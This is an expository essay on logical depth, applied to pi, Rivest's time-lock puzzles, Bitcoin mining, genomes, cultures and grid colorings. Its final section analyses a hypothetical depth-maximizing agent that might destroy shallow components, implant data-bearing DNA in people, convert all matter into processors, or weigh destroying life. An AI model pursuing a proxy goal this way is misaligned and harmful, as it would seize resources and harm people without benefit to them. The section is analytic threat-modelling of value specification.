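Bennett's second million digits are no harder, since computing two million digits and discarding half of them only slightly more than doubles the work.

The fast method needs a longer program. The simple method is little more than a loop containing a division, which might take roughly 1,000 bits. The fast method also needs routines for multiplying, dividing and taking square roots of very long numbers, which might add roughly 2,000 to 5,000 bits. At a significance of a few hundred bits, the first million digits could therefore have a depth of around 10¹². At a significance of 10,000 bits, their depth cannot exceed the running time of the fast method. This upper limit needs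 no unproved assumption, because a program shorter than 10,000 bits cannot be compressed by 10,000 bits.

The larger figure is not very informative, because a gap of a few thousand bits between the two methods could disappear on a different reference computer. Soler-Toscano and colleagues made what they describe as the first direct numerical estimates of logical depth by running about 9.7 trillion small Turing machines and timing the smallest ones that printed each short string. They left out the significance parameter, so for a string like π they would report the running time of the shortest program even if a slightly longer one were thousands of times faster.

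The string with a 1 at every prime position and a 0 elsewhere is shallower still. A very short program can produce it using the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime in turn. For the first million numbers, this takes between two and three million crossing-out steps.

A stretch of digits far into π is a better candidate for a deep string. A program of a few thousand bits can print the million binary digits that start at position 10¹⁵. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula that gives distant binary digits without the earlier ones, but a program using it must still add about one term for every four digits it skips. Every known method takes at least about 10¹⁴ steps on a serial computer, a hundred million times the length of the output. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible. A parallel computer could compute the terms of Plouffe's formula at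 the same time, so even these digits would have little depth if the reference computer were parallel.

### A puzzle meant to last until 2034

A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed one in 1996 that should take about as long to solve with many processors as with a single processor. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, illustrates this by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

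The creator of the puzzle multiplies two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n and a number t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then squares the remainder, and so on t times. The last remainder is

w = 2^(2ᵗ) mod n.

The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019) explains that in the last step the solver combines w with a published string z bit by bit, as in a one-time pad, to get the message.

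In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, called LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The number n was about 2,048 bits long, and the puzzle required about 80 trillion squarings. Rivest planned for it to last 35 years, until 2034, when the solution would open a time capsule. In the program that generated the puzzle, Rivest (1999) assumed that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second. At that speed the solution would have taken about 840 years, so the plan relied on computers becoming much faster.

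They became faster than he had expected. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in 2019 after three and a half years of computing. That is about 720,000 squarings a second, or 240 times Rivest's figure for 1999. According to diyhpl.us' *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a team led by Simon Peffers finished second, and Rivest congratulated both Fabrot and the team at a conference.

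### Why the puzzle's output is shallow

Rivest did not have to do the squarings himself, because he knew p and q. By Euler's theorem, 2 raised to the power (p − 1)(q − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Adding any multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) to the exponent therefore doesn't change the remainder. So one can replace the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

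For example, if p is 7 and q is 11, n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut divides 2¹⁰, which is 1,024, by 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is also 16.

For LCS35, finding the reduced exponent takes about 50 squarings, and raising 2 to that power takes about 2,050 more. Someone who knows the primes therefore needs about 2,100 squarings instead of 80 trillion. Anyone else must factor n to use this shortcut, and nobody knows how to do that for a well-chosen number of that size. A 2019 hacking contest included a version with a number that was easier to factor. In *Time Capsule*, goulov and ice (2019) explain how they factored it and applied Euler's theorem, and they list 120 solves for the challenge.

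The answer to the puzzle has 2,048 bits, so a literal program for it is short. To test whether the squarings produce depth, we need a longer output, as with the hash chain. Suppose a solver saves a million intermediate remainders, one after every 80 million squarings. The file takes 256 megabytes. A program that repeats the solver's work contains n, which takes 2,048 bits. A program that uses the shortcut instead contains p and q, which take 1,024 bits each, and multiplies them to get n. The shortcut program is longer only by the instructions that reduce the exponents, which might take a few hundred bits.

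The second program needs about 2,050 squarings for each saved remainder, or about 2 billion in total. If the creator chose the primes at random, they are almost incompressible, so this program counts at any significance above perhaps 1,000 bits. The depth of the file is then at most about 2 billion squarings, although the solver did 80 trillion. Saving remainders a thousand times further apart would multiply the solver's work by a thousand but barely change the depth, because the shortcut takes about the same number of squarings per remainder at any spacing. The file is therefore shallow compared with the work that went into it, but not as shallow as a string of zeros, because each bit still takes about one squaring to produce.

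This would be true even if Rivest had destroyed p and q as soon as he published n, because depth also counts programs that nobody could find. More generally, if a slow computation has a secret shortcut that takes k bits to write down, its output loses most of its depth at any significance above about k. The counting argument in the previous section almost certainly rules out such a shortcut for a random hash function, and nobody knows of one for SHA-256.

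Rivest has since set a harder puzzle, CSAIL2019, again with 2034 as the target. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), it has a 3,072-bit n and 2⁵⁶ squarings, and there are easier "milestone versions" with fewer squarings. The full puzzle takes about 900 times as many squarings as LCS35. Solving it in 15 years would require about 150 million squarings a second, some 200 times Fabrot's average speed. Someone who knows the primes needs only about 3,100 squarings, compared with 2,100 for LCS35.

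### How Bitcoin mining produces depth

Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, lists every payment made in the currency, and thousands of computers keep copies of it. The ledger consists of blocks of payments, each with an 80-byte header. The header contains a digest of the previous header, a digest of the block's payments, the time, a number called the target, and some bits that can take any value.

Mining is the search for a header that the network will accept. A miner fills in the free bits, applies SHA-256 twice to the header and reads the result as a number. If the number is below the target, the miner has found a valid block and receives a reward. Otherwise the miner changes the free bits, or rearranges the payments to change their digest, and tries again. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying one header after another. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the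 target so that the network finds a block every ten minutes on average.

Miners express the target as a difficulty, and the expected number of hashes per block is the difficulty times 2³². At a difficulty of 1.4 × 10¹⁴, roughly the level at the end of 2025, a block takes about 6 × 10²³ hashes on average, or 2⁷⁹. The exact date makes little difference, because doubling the difficulty adds only one to the exponent.

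A program that prints the ledger can either contain a block's header in full or omit 79 of its bits and try possible values for them until the hash falls below the target. About one header in 2⁷⁹ meets the target, so omitting 79 bits usually leaves about one solution to find. A fast program therefore needs about 79 extra bits to skip the search for one block.

A single header is deep only at a significance below about 79 bits. The probability that a miner would find it at the first attempt is 1 in 6 × 10²³. The network adds about 52,600 blocks a year, which together take 3.2 × 10²⁸ hashes and provide about 4.2 million bits of significance. The trade-off has the same form as for checkpoints. These depths are original calculations that assume SHA-256 behaves like a random function.

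| Significance s, in bits | Searches a program can skip | Depth of a year's blocks on a serial computer, in hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | About 12,700 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 4,000,000 | About 50,600 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 5,000,000 | All of them | No searches left, only copying |

Nearly all the hashes in a search fail, and the network keeps no record of them. The successful header is still evidence of a long search, because a hash that low would be extremely unlikely without one.

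On a serial reference computer, Bitcoin's ledger is far deeper than the 32-megabyte file of hash-chain checkpoints, which took 10¹⁵ calls. With enough processors, the order is reversed, because a computer can try all the candidates for a Bitcoin header at once but must compute the steps of a hash chain one after another. A million processors would reduce the depth of a year's blocks to about 3 × 10²² hashes, and enough processors to test every candidate together would reduce it to about 52,600 rounds, one for each block. The claim that Bitcoin's ledger is deep therefore assumes a reference computer with far fewer processors than that.

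The payments add almost nothing to this depth. The headers alone, about 4 megabytes a year, are as deep as the full blocks. If every block were empty, miners would need just as many hashes to find the headers.

### Electricity use

At 6 × 10²³ hashes every ten minutes, the network performs about 10²¹ hashes a second. If the average mining machine uses 20 joules per trillion hashes, the network draws about 20 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. That is roughly 175 terawatt-hours a year, or about 3.3 gigawatt-hours for each block. These estimates depend on the assumed efficiency, and at 30 joules per trillion hashes the network would use 50% more energy.

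### Whether Bitcoin's depth makes it valuable

Vidal and Delahaye cite Bitcoin as a practical example of the link between logical depth and intrinsic value. They write that the ledger's great depth makes it "nearly unfalsifiable in practice", meaning almost impossible to forge. Zenil uses the same example against them. He argues that mining consumes natural resources and artificially raises the logical depth of the world without any evident benefit. Even if someone broke SHA-256, he says, miners could switch to a stronger function, and mining would be just as hard to justify. More broadly, he objects that an ethics based on depth turns what might be a useful means into an end in itself.

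Vidal and Delahaye are right that the work protects the record. Suppose a forger wants to remove a payment from a block that is 100 blocks old. The change alters the digest of the payments, so the old header no longer matches the block, and the forger has to search for a new one. The next header contains a digest of the old header, so the forger has to replace that too, and so on up to the present. Replacing 100 blocks takes about 6 × 10²⁵ hashes, or nearly 17 hours of work by the whole network. Meanwhile other miners keep adding blocks, and the software follows the valid chain with the most work behind it. Anyone can check a header in a fraction of a second.

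Zenil's description of mining leaves out the benefit of this protection, which lets people who don't trust one another agree on who has paid whom without appointing anyone to keep the accounts. *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* explains depth as the amount of computation needed to replace an object with another that performs the same function. For Bitcoin, that amount depends on the function chosen. An ordinary database can replace the ledger with little computation if it only has to list payments, but if the ledger also has to be hard to forge without a trusted keeper, a replacement that relied on mining would need a comparable amount of work.

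But the value here comes from what the depth is used for, so the example does not show that depth is valuable in itself. A chain of empty blocks that nobody used could be just as deep. If miners doubled the number of their machines, the difficulty, the electricity use and the depth added each year would all double, but the network would still record payments at the same rate. Forging the ledger would cost twice as much. Someone who valued depth for its own sake would approve of the extra machines whether or not users needed that added security, unless the machines used resources that could have produced more depth elsewhere. This is the kind of waste Zenil objects to.

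A record can also become faster to forge while its depth stays the same. In 2009 a block took about 2³² hashes, or 4 billion. A modern machine that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ hashes a second could redo that search in about 20 microseconds. The early headers are as deep as ever, but their protection now comes from the work in later blocks.

Records can also be hard to forge without being deep. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, though anyone can check it. The key may have only 256 bits, so a short program that contains it can print any number of signatures quickly. Like the remainders in Rivest's puzzle, the signatures are shallow even though outsiders cannot reproduce them. Ethereum, another large blockchain network, stopped mining in 2022 and now relies on signatures from participants who put up a deposit and can lose it if they cheat. The change eliminated the searches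 that had made its blocks deep, along with nearly all of its electricity use, and people still use Ethereum to record payments.

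## How deep organisms and cultures are

Bitcoin's ledger is deep if SHA-256 behaves like a random function, and one can calculate roughly how deep. Nobody can do this for a bacterium or a book. The argument that they are deep relies on plausible accounts of how they arose, and a few indirect measurements support it.

### The history in a DNA molecule

Bennett writes in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a nontrivial history. The 9-million-bit genome of *E. coli* encodes several thousand proteins, including those that copy the genome. A program that just lists the letters leaves it a coincidence that the parts work together. A shorter program might derive how they fit together by simulating chemistry, mutation and selection over billions of years. The molecule is deep if no fast program is nearly as short as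 that one.

Age alone does not make an object deep. Bennett observes that isotope ratios in old rocks show when they solidified, but that the rocks are shallow if a computer can quickly simulate the aging. Radioactive decay follows a simple formula, so a program can calculate the ratio after three billion years as easily as after three. An igneous rock scores high on a rival measure, thermodynamic depth, which counts the entropy that an object's actual history produced.

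### An Earth without chance

Evolution depended on many accidents, such as which mutation occurred and which animal a falling tree hit. To separate depth from this randomness, Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with a pseudorandom choice, made by a deterministic program whose output looks random. The whole history then follows from the laws of physics, a starting state and the program's code. Evolution would presumably still produce species, though different ones.

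Every object on that Earth has a short description, because a program can simulate the planet up to a given moment and print what is at a given place. Specifying one second in four billion years and one cubic micrometer in a ten-kilometer layer around the surface takes about 180 bits. If the laws, the starting state and the generator took another 100,000 bits, a 9-million-bit genome would have a Kolmogorov complexity of little more than 100,000 bits. Bennett concludes that complex objects on that Earth would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as if real chance had shaped them.

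Depth therefore doesn't depend on the information that chance supplies. But the substitution also makes some shallow things deep. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow on the real Earth. On Bennett's Earth, the record follows from the same 100,000 bits as everything else, so its literal program is highly compressible, and unless there is a shortcut, the only good explanation of the record is a simulation of the planet's history. This doesn't refute Bennett, who makes his claim only about complex objects. But the thought experiment can't show which parts of a real genome are deep, because on the substitute Earth the accidental parts are deep too.

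### Accidents and selected structure

On the real Earth, the frozen accidents in a genome have no description shorter than themselves. A fast program can store them verbatim and still be incompressible, so they add no depth. Bennett cites the differences between equivalent proteins and noncoding DNA as signs that selection leaves much of the sequence free. Repeated stretches add no depth either.

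That leaves the part that selection fixed and that no fast program can derive. Suppose, using invented proportions, that chance settled 7 million of the 9 million bits in the *E. coli* genome and selection settled the other 2 million. A program could contain the 7 million bits and work out the rest by simulating which versions of the cell survive. The literal program would then be compressible by 2 million bits, minus the length of the simulation's instructions. At a significance of a million bits, the genome would be deep as long as no fast method could predict more than about half of the selected bits.

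A whole organism contains many more accidents than its genome does. In the discussion printed with Bennett's 1994 paper, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann remarked that development adds a large amount of partly random information, which makes a human being much more individual than their DNA. For example, identical twins have different fingerprints. A fast program can store such details verbatim too, so individuality by itself does not add depth, though what a person has learned or worked out might.

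Nobody has found useful bounds on the depth of a genome. By the slow growth law, a genome is unlikely to be much deeper than the number of steps needed to simulate the history that produced it, but nobody knows how much physics the simulation would have to include. Nobody has proved a lower bound for a genome, although Bennett can give one for an artificial string. His program simulates every computation of fewer than 2ⁿ steps and prints the first n-bit string that those computations produce from coin tosses with a probability below 2⁻ⁿᐟ². By construction, the string is 2ⁿ-deep with a significance of somewhat less than n/2 bits. But n has to be at least a few thousand, and the program's running time is doubly exponential in n, so no physical computer could finish running it.

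### Evolution and culture as cumulative computation

In *Organized Complexity* (2016), Delahaye and Vidal attribute the growth of depth on Earth to the growth of memory. In their view, the universe computed before life existed, but almost nothing stored the results. Hydrogen atoms, for example, are identical whatever has happened to them. RNA and DNA could store results, so evolution could modify organisms that already worked instead of starting from scratch. They see nervous systems, language, writing and computers as further memory mechanisms. A scientist who reads a proof can build on it without having to rediscover it.

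Memory lets depth accumulate, but it preserves accidents as well as solutions. Words for "dog" differ between languages without being more or less useful, so much of a dictionary may be as accidental as the neutral letters of a genome. Delahaye and Vidal also consider a program that runs for a long time and prints 1,000 zeros, which are still shallow. They conclude that deep objects can't be trivial. This is true if "trivial" means quick to produce, but a deep object can still be meaningless, like a file of hash-chain checkpoints.

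Worthless by-products of a culture can be deep too. Outside the hotel where he gave his 1994 paper, Bennett found a pull-tab from a beer can. He thought it so implausible without something like biological evolution to produce it that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. When someone in the audience asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much".

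How much depth the Alhambra adds to a civilization depends partly on the reference computer. A parallel machine can simulate everything in a civilization at once, so the palace adds depth only if it contains evidence of something that a civilization without it would have been unlikely to produce. On a serial machine, the extra work of simulating the palace's builders also adds depth.

The size of the description matters too. If the pull-tab's shape and composition take 10,000 bits to describe, a literal program for it can't be compressed by much more than that, so the tab is shallow at higher significance levels. A long book has room for far more evidence of depth.

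### The biosphere's computing rate

If evolution is a computation, one can ask how fast it runs. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, describe the biosphere as a parallel supercomputer. They combine biomass surveys with average genome sizes to estimate that it contains 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs of DNA, give or take about two-thirds, in some 5 × 10³⁰ cells. They count transcribing one letter of DNA into RNA as one operation. Multiplying the number of base pairs by 30 letters a second gives a potential speed of about 10³⁹ operations a second, or 10²² times their figure for Tianhe-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time.

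That number assumes that all DNA is active at once. Landenmark and colleagues note that *E. coli* at body temperature transcribes about a quarter of its genes, and that the share in nature is probably much lower. The number is too high even as a maximum. Thirty letters a second is the speed of a single enzyme, so the multiplication assumes a separate enzyme for every letter, although each enzyme covers several dozen. In their abstract they claim only that the speed exceeds 10²⁴ operations a second. Over four billion years at a constant rate, that lower figure would give a total of about 10⁴¹ operations, and the higher one about 10⁵⁶.

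Most of this work is duplicated. About two-thirds of the DNA is in plants, and nearly all the cells of a tree contain the same genome. Even if bacteria and other prokaryotes had a trillion different genomes, there would be about 5 × 10¹⁸ copies of each. Copies add almost nothing to depth, but Landenmark and colleagues count every base pair as unique information, even in clones, because each organism interacts differently with its surroundings. These differences matter to evolution only if they affect which descendants survive. Landenmark and colleagues mention counting distinct functional genes instead, which would come closer to measuring depth.

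The depth of life could therefore be lower or higher than these totals. A program that avoided the duplicated work might need far fewer steps, but a computer needs many steps to simulate the copying of one letter, and transcription is only part of what happens in a cell.

### Decompression time as a stand-in for depth

A compressed file resembles a short program, and decompressing it resembles running the program. In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) therefore used decompression time to estimate the depth of images. They chose 56 black-and-white pictures of 600 by 600 pixels, including faces, microprocessors, handwriting, fractals, plain rectangles and computer-generated noise. They saved the pictures as PNG files, shrank the files further with two optimizing programs, and timed how long a laptop took to decompress each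 one. To reduce the effect of other activity on the computer, they averaged at least 30 runs, each with the pictures in a new random order.

The decompression times fell into eight groups. Pictures of microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took longest. Noise took less time than everything except pictures of a single uniform color, even though the noise files were among the largest. File size and decompression time showed no significant correlation. The method also behaved as expected in simpler tests. When Zenil and colleagues drew more random lines on a white picture until it was almost entirely black, the decompression time first rose and then fell.

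The ranking resembles what one would expect from depth, but the slowest picture took only 2.46 times as long as the fastest, a difference of about a tenth of a second. True depths of strings of the same length can differ by a factor of billions. Engineers design image formats so that every file opens quickly, which means decompression time can't reveal a long computation. If someone turned 1,400 hash-chain checkpoints into a picture of this size, PNG software would compress it no better than noise, and it would rank near the bottom even if the hashing had taken years.

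Decompression time can also overstate depth, as fractals show. Bennett rejected self-similarity as a measure of organization partly because simple cellular automata can produce self-similar patterns quickly. Many fractals are therefore shallow, but the PNG software does not find the rule behind them and spends a long time assembling them from small pieces. So decompression time is not a reliable lower limit on depth, although Zenil and colleagues call it a lower limit. They acknowledge leaving out the significance parameter and suggest testing whether slightly longer files would decompress faster.

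Zenil himself later described a more basic problem in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015), written with Marshall and Tegnér. Common compression programs only estimate entropy rates. These programs can exploit repetition but miss the rule behind the digits of π. For short strings, the three researchers instead looked for the smallest Turing machine that prints each string and counted its steps, much as Soler-Toscano and colleagues had done.

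They applied this method to an experiment in which scout ants told their nestmates the way through a maze. For 15 sequences of left and right turns, estimated depth correlated at 0.75 with the time the scouts needed to pass on the route. The correlation for estimated Kolmogorov complexity was slightly higher, at 0.82. But the sequences were only two to six turns long, and the estimated depths ranged from 2 to 7 steps, hardly more than it takes to write the sequences down. Six right turns in a row had the same estimated depth as a route with a left turn in the middle, although the scouts needed an average of 88 seconds to pass on the first and 220 seconds for the second.

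### Daisyworld

In *Ecosystem complexity through the lens of logical depth*, the ecologist Cédric Gaucherel measures depth by timing simulations instead of decompression. His test case is Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings while white daisies reflect it and cool them. As the sun grows brighter, white daisies spread and keep the planet habitable. For each version of this world, he looks for the shortest program that can model it and times one run, or several if the program involves chance. The more realistic versions turned out to be deeper.

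This is weak evidence about ecosystems. A more realistic simulation usually requires more calculation, so the running time would probably rise whether or not the simulated world had become better organized. The measured time is also only that of the shortest program the modeler could find. The simplest Daisyworlds settle into a steady state, which a program could calculate directly from the equations much faster than by following the daisies step by step.

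### A coloring that took years to find

Some cultural objects in mathematics are simple enough to analyze. In November 2009 the computer scientist William Gasarch offered $289, a dollar per cell, for a way to color a 17-by-17 grid with four colors so that no rectangle with sides along the rows and columns has four corners of the same color.

Nobody knew whether such a coloring existed. In any four-coloring, at least one color must cover 73 or more of the 289 cells. In *Rectangle Free Coloring of Grids*, Fenner, Gasarch and colleagues (2010) knew only one way to prove a coloring impossible, by showing that any set of that size must contain a rectangle. But in 2008 their computer had found a set of 74 cells without one. *An NP-Complete Problem in Grid Coloring* (2012) reports that people tried several kinds of software on the problem, and that one person offered to solve it in exchange for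 a $5,000 computer.

Bernd Steinbach and Christian Posthoff found solutions for the 17-by-17 and 18-by-18 grids in 2012. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no constraints. In *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity*, they count about 1.17 × 10¹⁹⁵ ways to color the 18-by-18 grid. Checking a solution is easy by comparison, since the 17-by-17 grid has only 18,496 rectangles. Gasarch asked two colleagues to verify the 17-by-17 coloring separately, and two more people verified it later, according to Computational Complexity's *THE 17x17 PROBLEM HAS BEEN SOLVED* (2012).

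The computer scientist Kenneth Regan asks in *How Deep is Your Coloring* (2012) whether the result is deep. The problem takes only a few lines to state, but solving it took a great deal of computing. Rearranging the rows, columns or colors of one solution produces others, so Regan considers the solution that comes first when all of them are written as 578-bit strings and sorted. This string seems deep to him, assuming the problem can be stated in fewer than 500 bits.

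The coloring that Steinbach and Posthoff published is a weaker candidate. By their count, each 18-by-18 solution belongs to a family of about 9.8 × 10³² equivalent ones. Specifying one of them takes up to 110 bits, which are as accidental as the neutral letters of a genome. Both strings are also very short, and Bennett said in 1994 that depth is reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand bits.

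The colorings also have patterns that make them easier to describe. For the 18-by-18 grid, Steinbach and Posthoff placed one color and obtained the other three by rotating it through 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Tom Sirgedas had colored a 21-by-12 grid after noticing that a known rectangle-free set, divided into blocks of 3 by 3 cells, contained either all of a block's diagonal or none of it. In *Avoiding Monochromatic Rectangles Using Shift Patterns*, Liu, Chew and Heule (2020) required each row of a small block to repeat the row above it, shifted by one cell, and arranged the blocks in the same way. With these rules, a SAT solver found a new 18-by-18 coloring in less than a second. An earlier solver had needed about seven hours to place only the first color for the rotation method.

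The rules reduce the number of bits that a program has to store, as the following original calculation shows.

| Way of describing an 18-by-18 coloring | Bits needed for the cells |
|---|---|
| List the color of every cell | 648 |
| Place one color and rotate it | 162 |
| Fill 36 cells and shift them | 72 |

A program that contains the 72 bits and the shifting rules might be a few hundred bits long, and it prints the new coloring almost at once, so the coloring is shallow at any significance above a few hundred bits. Steinbach and Posthoff's coloring is also shallow, because of its rotation rule. People searched for years to find out that such colorings exist, but a program can produce one from a concise description with very little of that work.

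In a comment on Regan's post, Gasarch asked whether anyone had proved a natural string deep, since such a proof would explain why the colorings are so hard to find. A collection of solutions for many grids would be a better candidate than a single coloring because it would be longer. It would be deep only if no common pattern generated most of the solutions, and a general construction already exists for some sizes, including the 25-by-30 grid with five colors. In 2020 Liu and colleagues used shift patterns to search for a five-coloring of the 26-by-26 grid but did not find one. Listing the colors in such a solution would take about 1,570 bits, which is still too short for a robust claim of depth.

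## What a depth maximizer would build

Nobody can say how deep a culture is, but the slow growth law limits how much depth any process can create in a given number of steps. That limit is enough to compare a culture with hash chains that run on the same machines. Suppose an agent whose only goal is to increase logical depth controls 1,000 processors for about three years, long enough for each to make T = 10¹⁵ hash calls. Each processor has its own store, which is blank at the start. The agent considers four products:

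- One chain: a single processor runs a hash chain and saves a million checkpoints, a file of 32 megabytes. The other processors can't speed it up, so they stay idle.
- Different chains: every processor runs a chain from its own starting string and saves its own file.
- Copies: one processor runs a chain, and every store receives a copy of the file.
- A culture: the processors simulate a society whose members read and build on one another's work, and the stores hold what they produce.

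What an agent should build to maximize depth depends on how it combines the depths of separate things. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components, such as people, countries, celestial bodies or galaxies, and list five quantities an agent could maximize: the depth of everything taken together, the sum of the components' depths, the depth of the shallowest component, the depth of the deepest one, and the product of all the components' depths. They describe the product as a compromise between considering only the shallowest component and only the deepest.

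The table applies these rules, treating each store as a component. This original calculation is for a serial reference computer and assumes the chains have no shortcut. At a significance of a million bits, the depth of a single file is within half a percent of T.

| What the agent maximizes | One chain | Different chains | Copies | Culture, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the whole | T | 1,000 T | T | 1,000 T |
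| Sum over the stores | T | 1,000 T | 1,000 T | 1,000,000 T |
| Shallowest store | Almost nothing | T | T | 1,000 T |
| Deepest store | T | T | T | 1,000 T |
| Product over the stores | Far below T¹⁰⁰⁰ | T¹⁰⁰⁰ | T¹⁰⁰⁰ | (1,000 T)¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Different chains make the whole deeper than a single file, because a serial computer has to run them one after another, while copies add almost no depth. Under the other four rules, copies do as well as different chains and take a thousandth of the hashing.

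The limits for the culture are higher because its members share their results. A serial computer could simulate the entire culture in about 1,000 T hash calls, so no store can be much deeper than that. But a store could approach that limit if it contained evidence of what all the processors had done.

Hash files can be shared too. If the agent runs 1,000 different chains and copies all the files to every store, each store holds 32 gigabytes with a depth of about 1,000 T. This reaches every limit in the last column, apart from small overheads. At a gigabit per second, each store receives the files in about four minutes. No culture on the same processors can do noticeably better under any of the five rules, provided the stores are large enough.

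An agent that maximizes the sum of the stores' depths, their product, or the depth of the shallowest store therefore has reason to copy one deep file to every store, whether the file contains one chain or a thousand. To maximize the depth of the deepest store, the agent needs only a single long chain if it has only one processor or the reference computer is parallel. Otherwise it can do better by collecting all the files in one place.

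Vidal and Delahaye point out that sharing information, unlike sharing oil, costs almost nothing, which makes it easy to distribute knowledge equally. But meaningless files are just as easy to distribute equally.

### How the choice of components matters

Under the sum rule, an agent that can create new components should create as many as possible. Filling a new 32-megabyte store with a copy takes less than a second and adds T to the sum, while computing a new chain of the same depth takes three years. If the components are fixed, the agent gains nothing from a second copy in the same place.

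The rule about the shallowest component has a different problem. If celestial bodies count as components, the Sun may be among the shallowest, and the agent could not deepen it by storing a file there because turbulent gas would not preserve the file. Nothing the agent did elsewhere would then improve its score. If the agent could remove components, it might raise the minimum depth by destroying the shallowest ones.

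Making people the components would not ensure that their lives improved. DNA can store two bits per letter, so a molecule of 128 million letters, about the length of some human chromosomes, could hold a checkpoint file. An agent that found a safe way to put such a molecule in everyone's body would raise the depth of the shallowest person without benefiting that person.

### Counting simultaneous operations as one step

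In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Machta, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, measures a history in parallel steps instead of serial ones. Machta imagines a computer with many identical processors that share one memory. In one step, each processor can read a memory cell, do a simple operation and write the result. A serial computer takes about a million steps to add a million numbers, but the parallel computer adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing after about 20 rounds.

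Machta defines the parallel depth of a physical system as the average number of parallel steps needed to generate a typical state of the system, using the fastest method and a supply of random bits. He prefers counting parallel steps to counting total work because a larger sample of gas takes more work to simulate but isn't more complex.

He illustrates the difference with the Sun and the biosphere. He crudely estimates computational work by multiplying each system's mass by the time a simulation would have to cover. For the Sun he uses 10³⁰ kilograms and a million years, and for the biosphere 10²⁰ kilograms and a billion years. The Sun then requires ten million times as much work as the biosphere, but the biosphere has a thousand times the parallel depth.

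A parallel computer can simulate two independent systems at once, so the parallel depth of the pair is the greater of the two depths, not their sum. By this measure, 1,000 different chains are no deeper than one. The limit also falls to T, both for each store and for the whole culture, and copies of a single chain reach it under all five rules.

Significance changes this result somewhat. Machta's measure has no significance parameter, but Bennett's definition keeps one even when the reference computer is parallel. At a significance of 1,000 bits, a program can store three checkpoints, which reduce the parallel depth of a single chain to T/4. With four different chains, three checkpoints leave at least one chain uncut, so the depth of the whole is T, and a fifth chain would add no depth. At a million bits, a single chain has a parallel depth of about 2.6 × 10¹¹ calls, while 1,000 different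 chains together have a depth of about 2.5 × 10¹⁴.

The number of processors in the reference computer must also be limited. Machta allows it to grow as a power of the system's size, but not exponentially, because exponentially many processors would make even complex histories short. In the hash chain, for example, a computer with 2²⁵⁶ processors could apply the hash function to every possible digest at once and store the results in a table. Combining the table with itself would give the result of two steps for every digest. Each repetition would double the number of steps, so about 50 rounds would cover all 10¹⁵.

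How much the agent would want to control depends heavily on whether it maximizes serial or parallel depth. If it maximizes the serial depth of the whole, every additional processor adds another T, so it has a reason to turn all available matter into processors, storage and power plants. If it maximizes parallel depth, it mainly needs a few very fast processors that run for as long as possible. Extra matter would help only indirectly, for example by protecting the machines or supplying energy later.

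Parallel depth also depends on the unproved assumption that some computations are inherently sequential. Machta notes that if every efficient computation could be efficiently parallelized, no process that a computer can simulate in polynomial time would have much depth. He also suggests accepting close approximations when sampling a system's states. Pseudorandom strings would then have no depth, because coin tosses imitate them well enough. The comparison here uses Bennett's definition, which requires a program to print the exact string.

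### How close a culture could come

A simulated culture would probably fall well short of its limit. To match the different chains on a serial computer at a significance of a million bits, it would have to waste fewer than four steps in a million. Two members who learned the same arithmetic would duplicate some work, and many of their thoughts would leave no record. A program could also compute parts of the simulation, such as the motion of the air, by a faster method that gave the same results.

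Some natural processes have surprising shortcuts of this kind. In one model that Machta discusses, particles wander outward from the center of a cluster and stick where they first leave it. Particles join one at a time under the model's rules, but a parallel method builds a cluster of 10,000 particles in about 10 steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a related model in which particles arrive from outside and form branches.

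A living culture is harder to compare because its computation happens in brains instead of processors. A resting person uses about 100 watts, and one common estimate of the brain's speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second, although estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more. With the same power, hardware as efficient as today's Bitcoin miners could compute 5 × 10¹² hashes a second, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ elementary steps if each hash takes 3,000. If all these operations are counted as steps on a serial computer, the hardware seems to do better, but the uncertainty about brains is large enough to reverse the result.

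The hash chain has a clearer advantage on a parallel computer. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while one processor can compute 10 million hashes a second in sequence. Even if simulating each firing took thousands of successive steps, the chain would still gain depth faster.

### Keeping organisms for the depth they already have

The agent in the table starts with blank stores, but a real one would start in a world that already has organisms and cultures. If the depth of life is near the lower total given earlier, 10⁴¹ operations, a serial computer as fast as the entire Bitcoin network would need about a billion years to match it. Destroying life before copying what it contains could therefore set the agent back a very long time.

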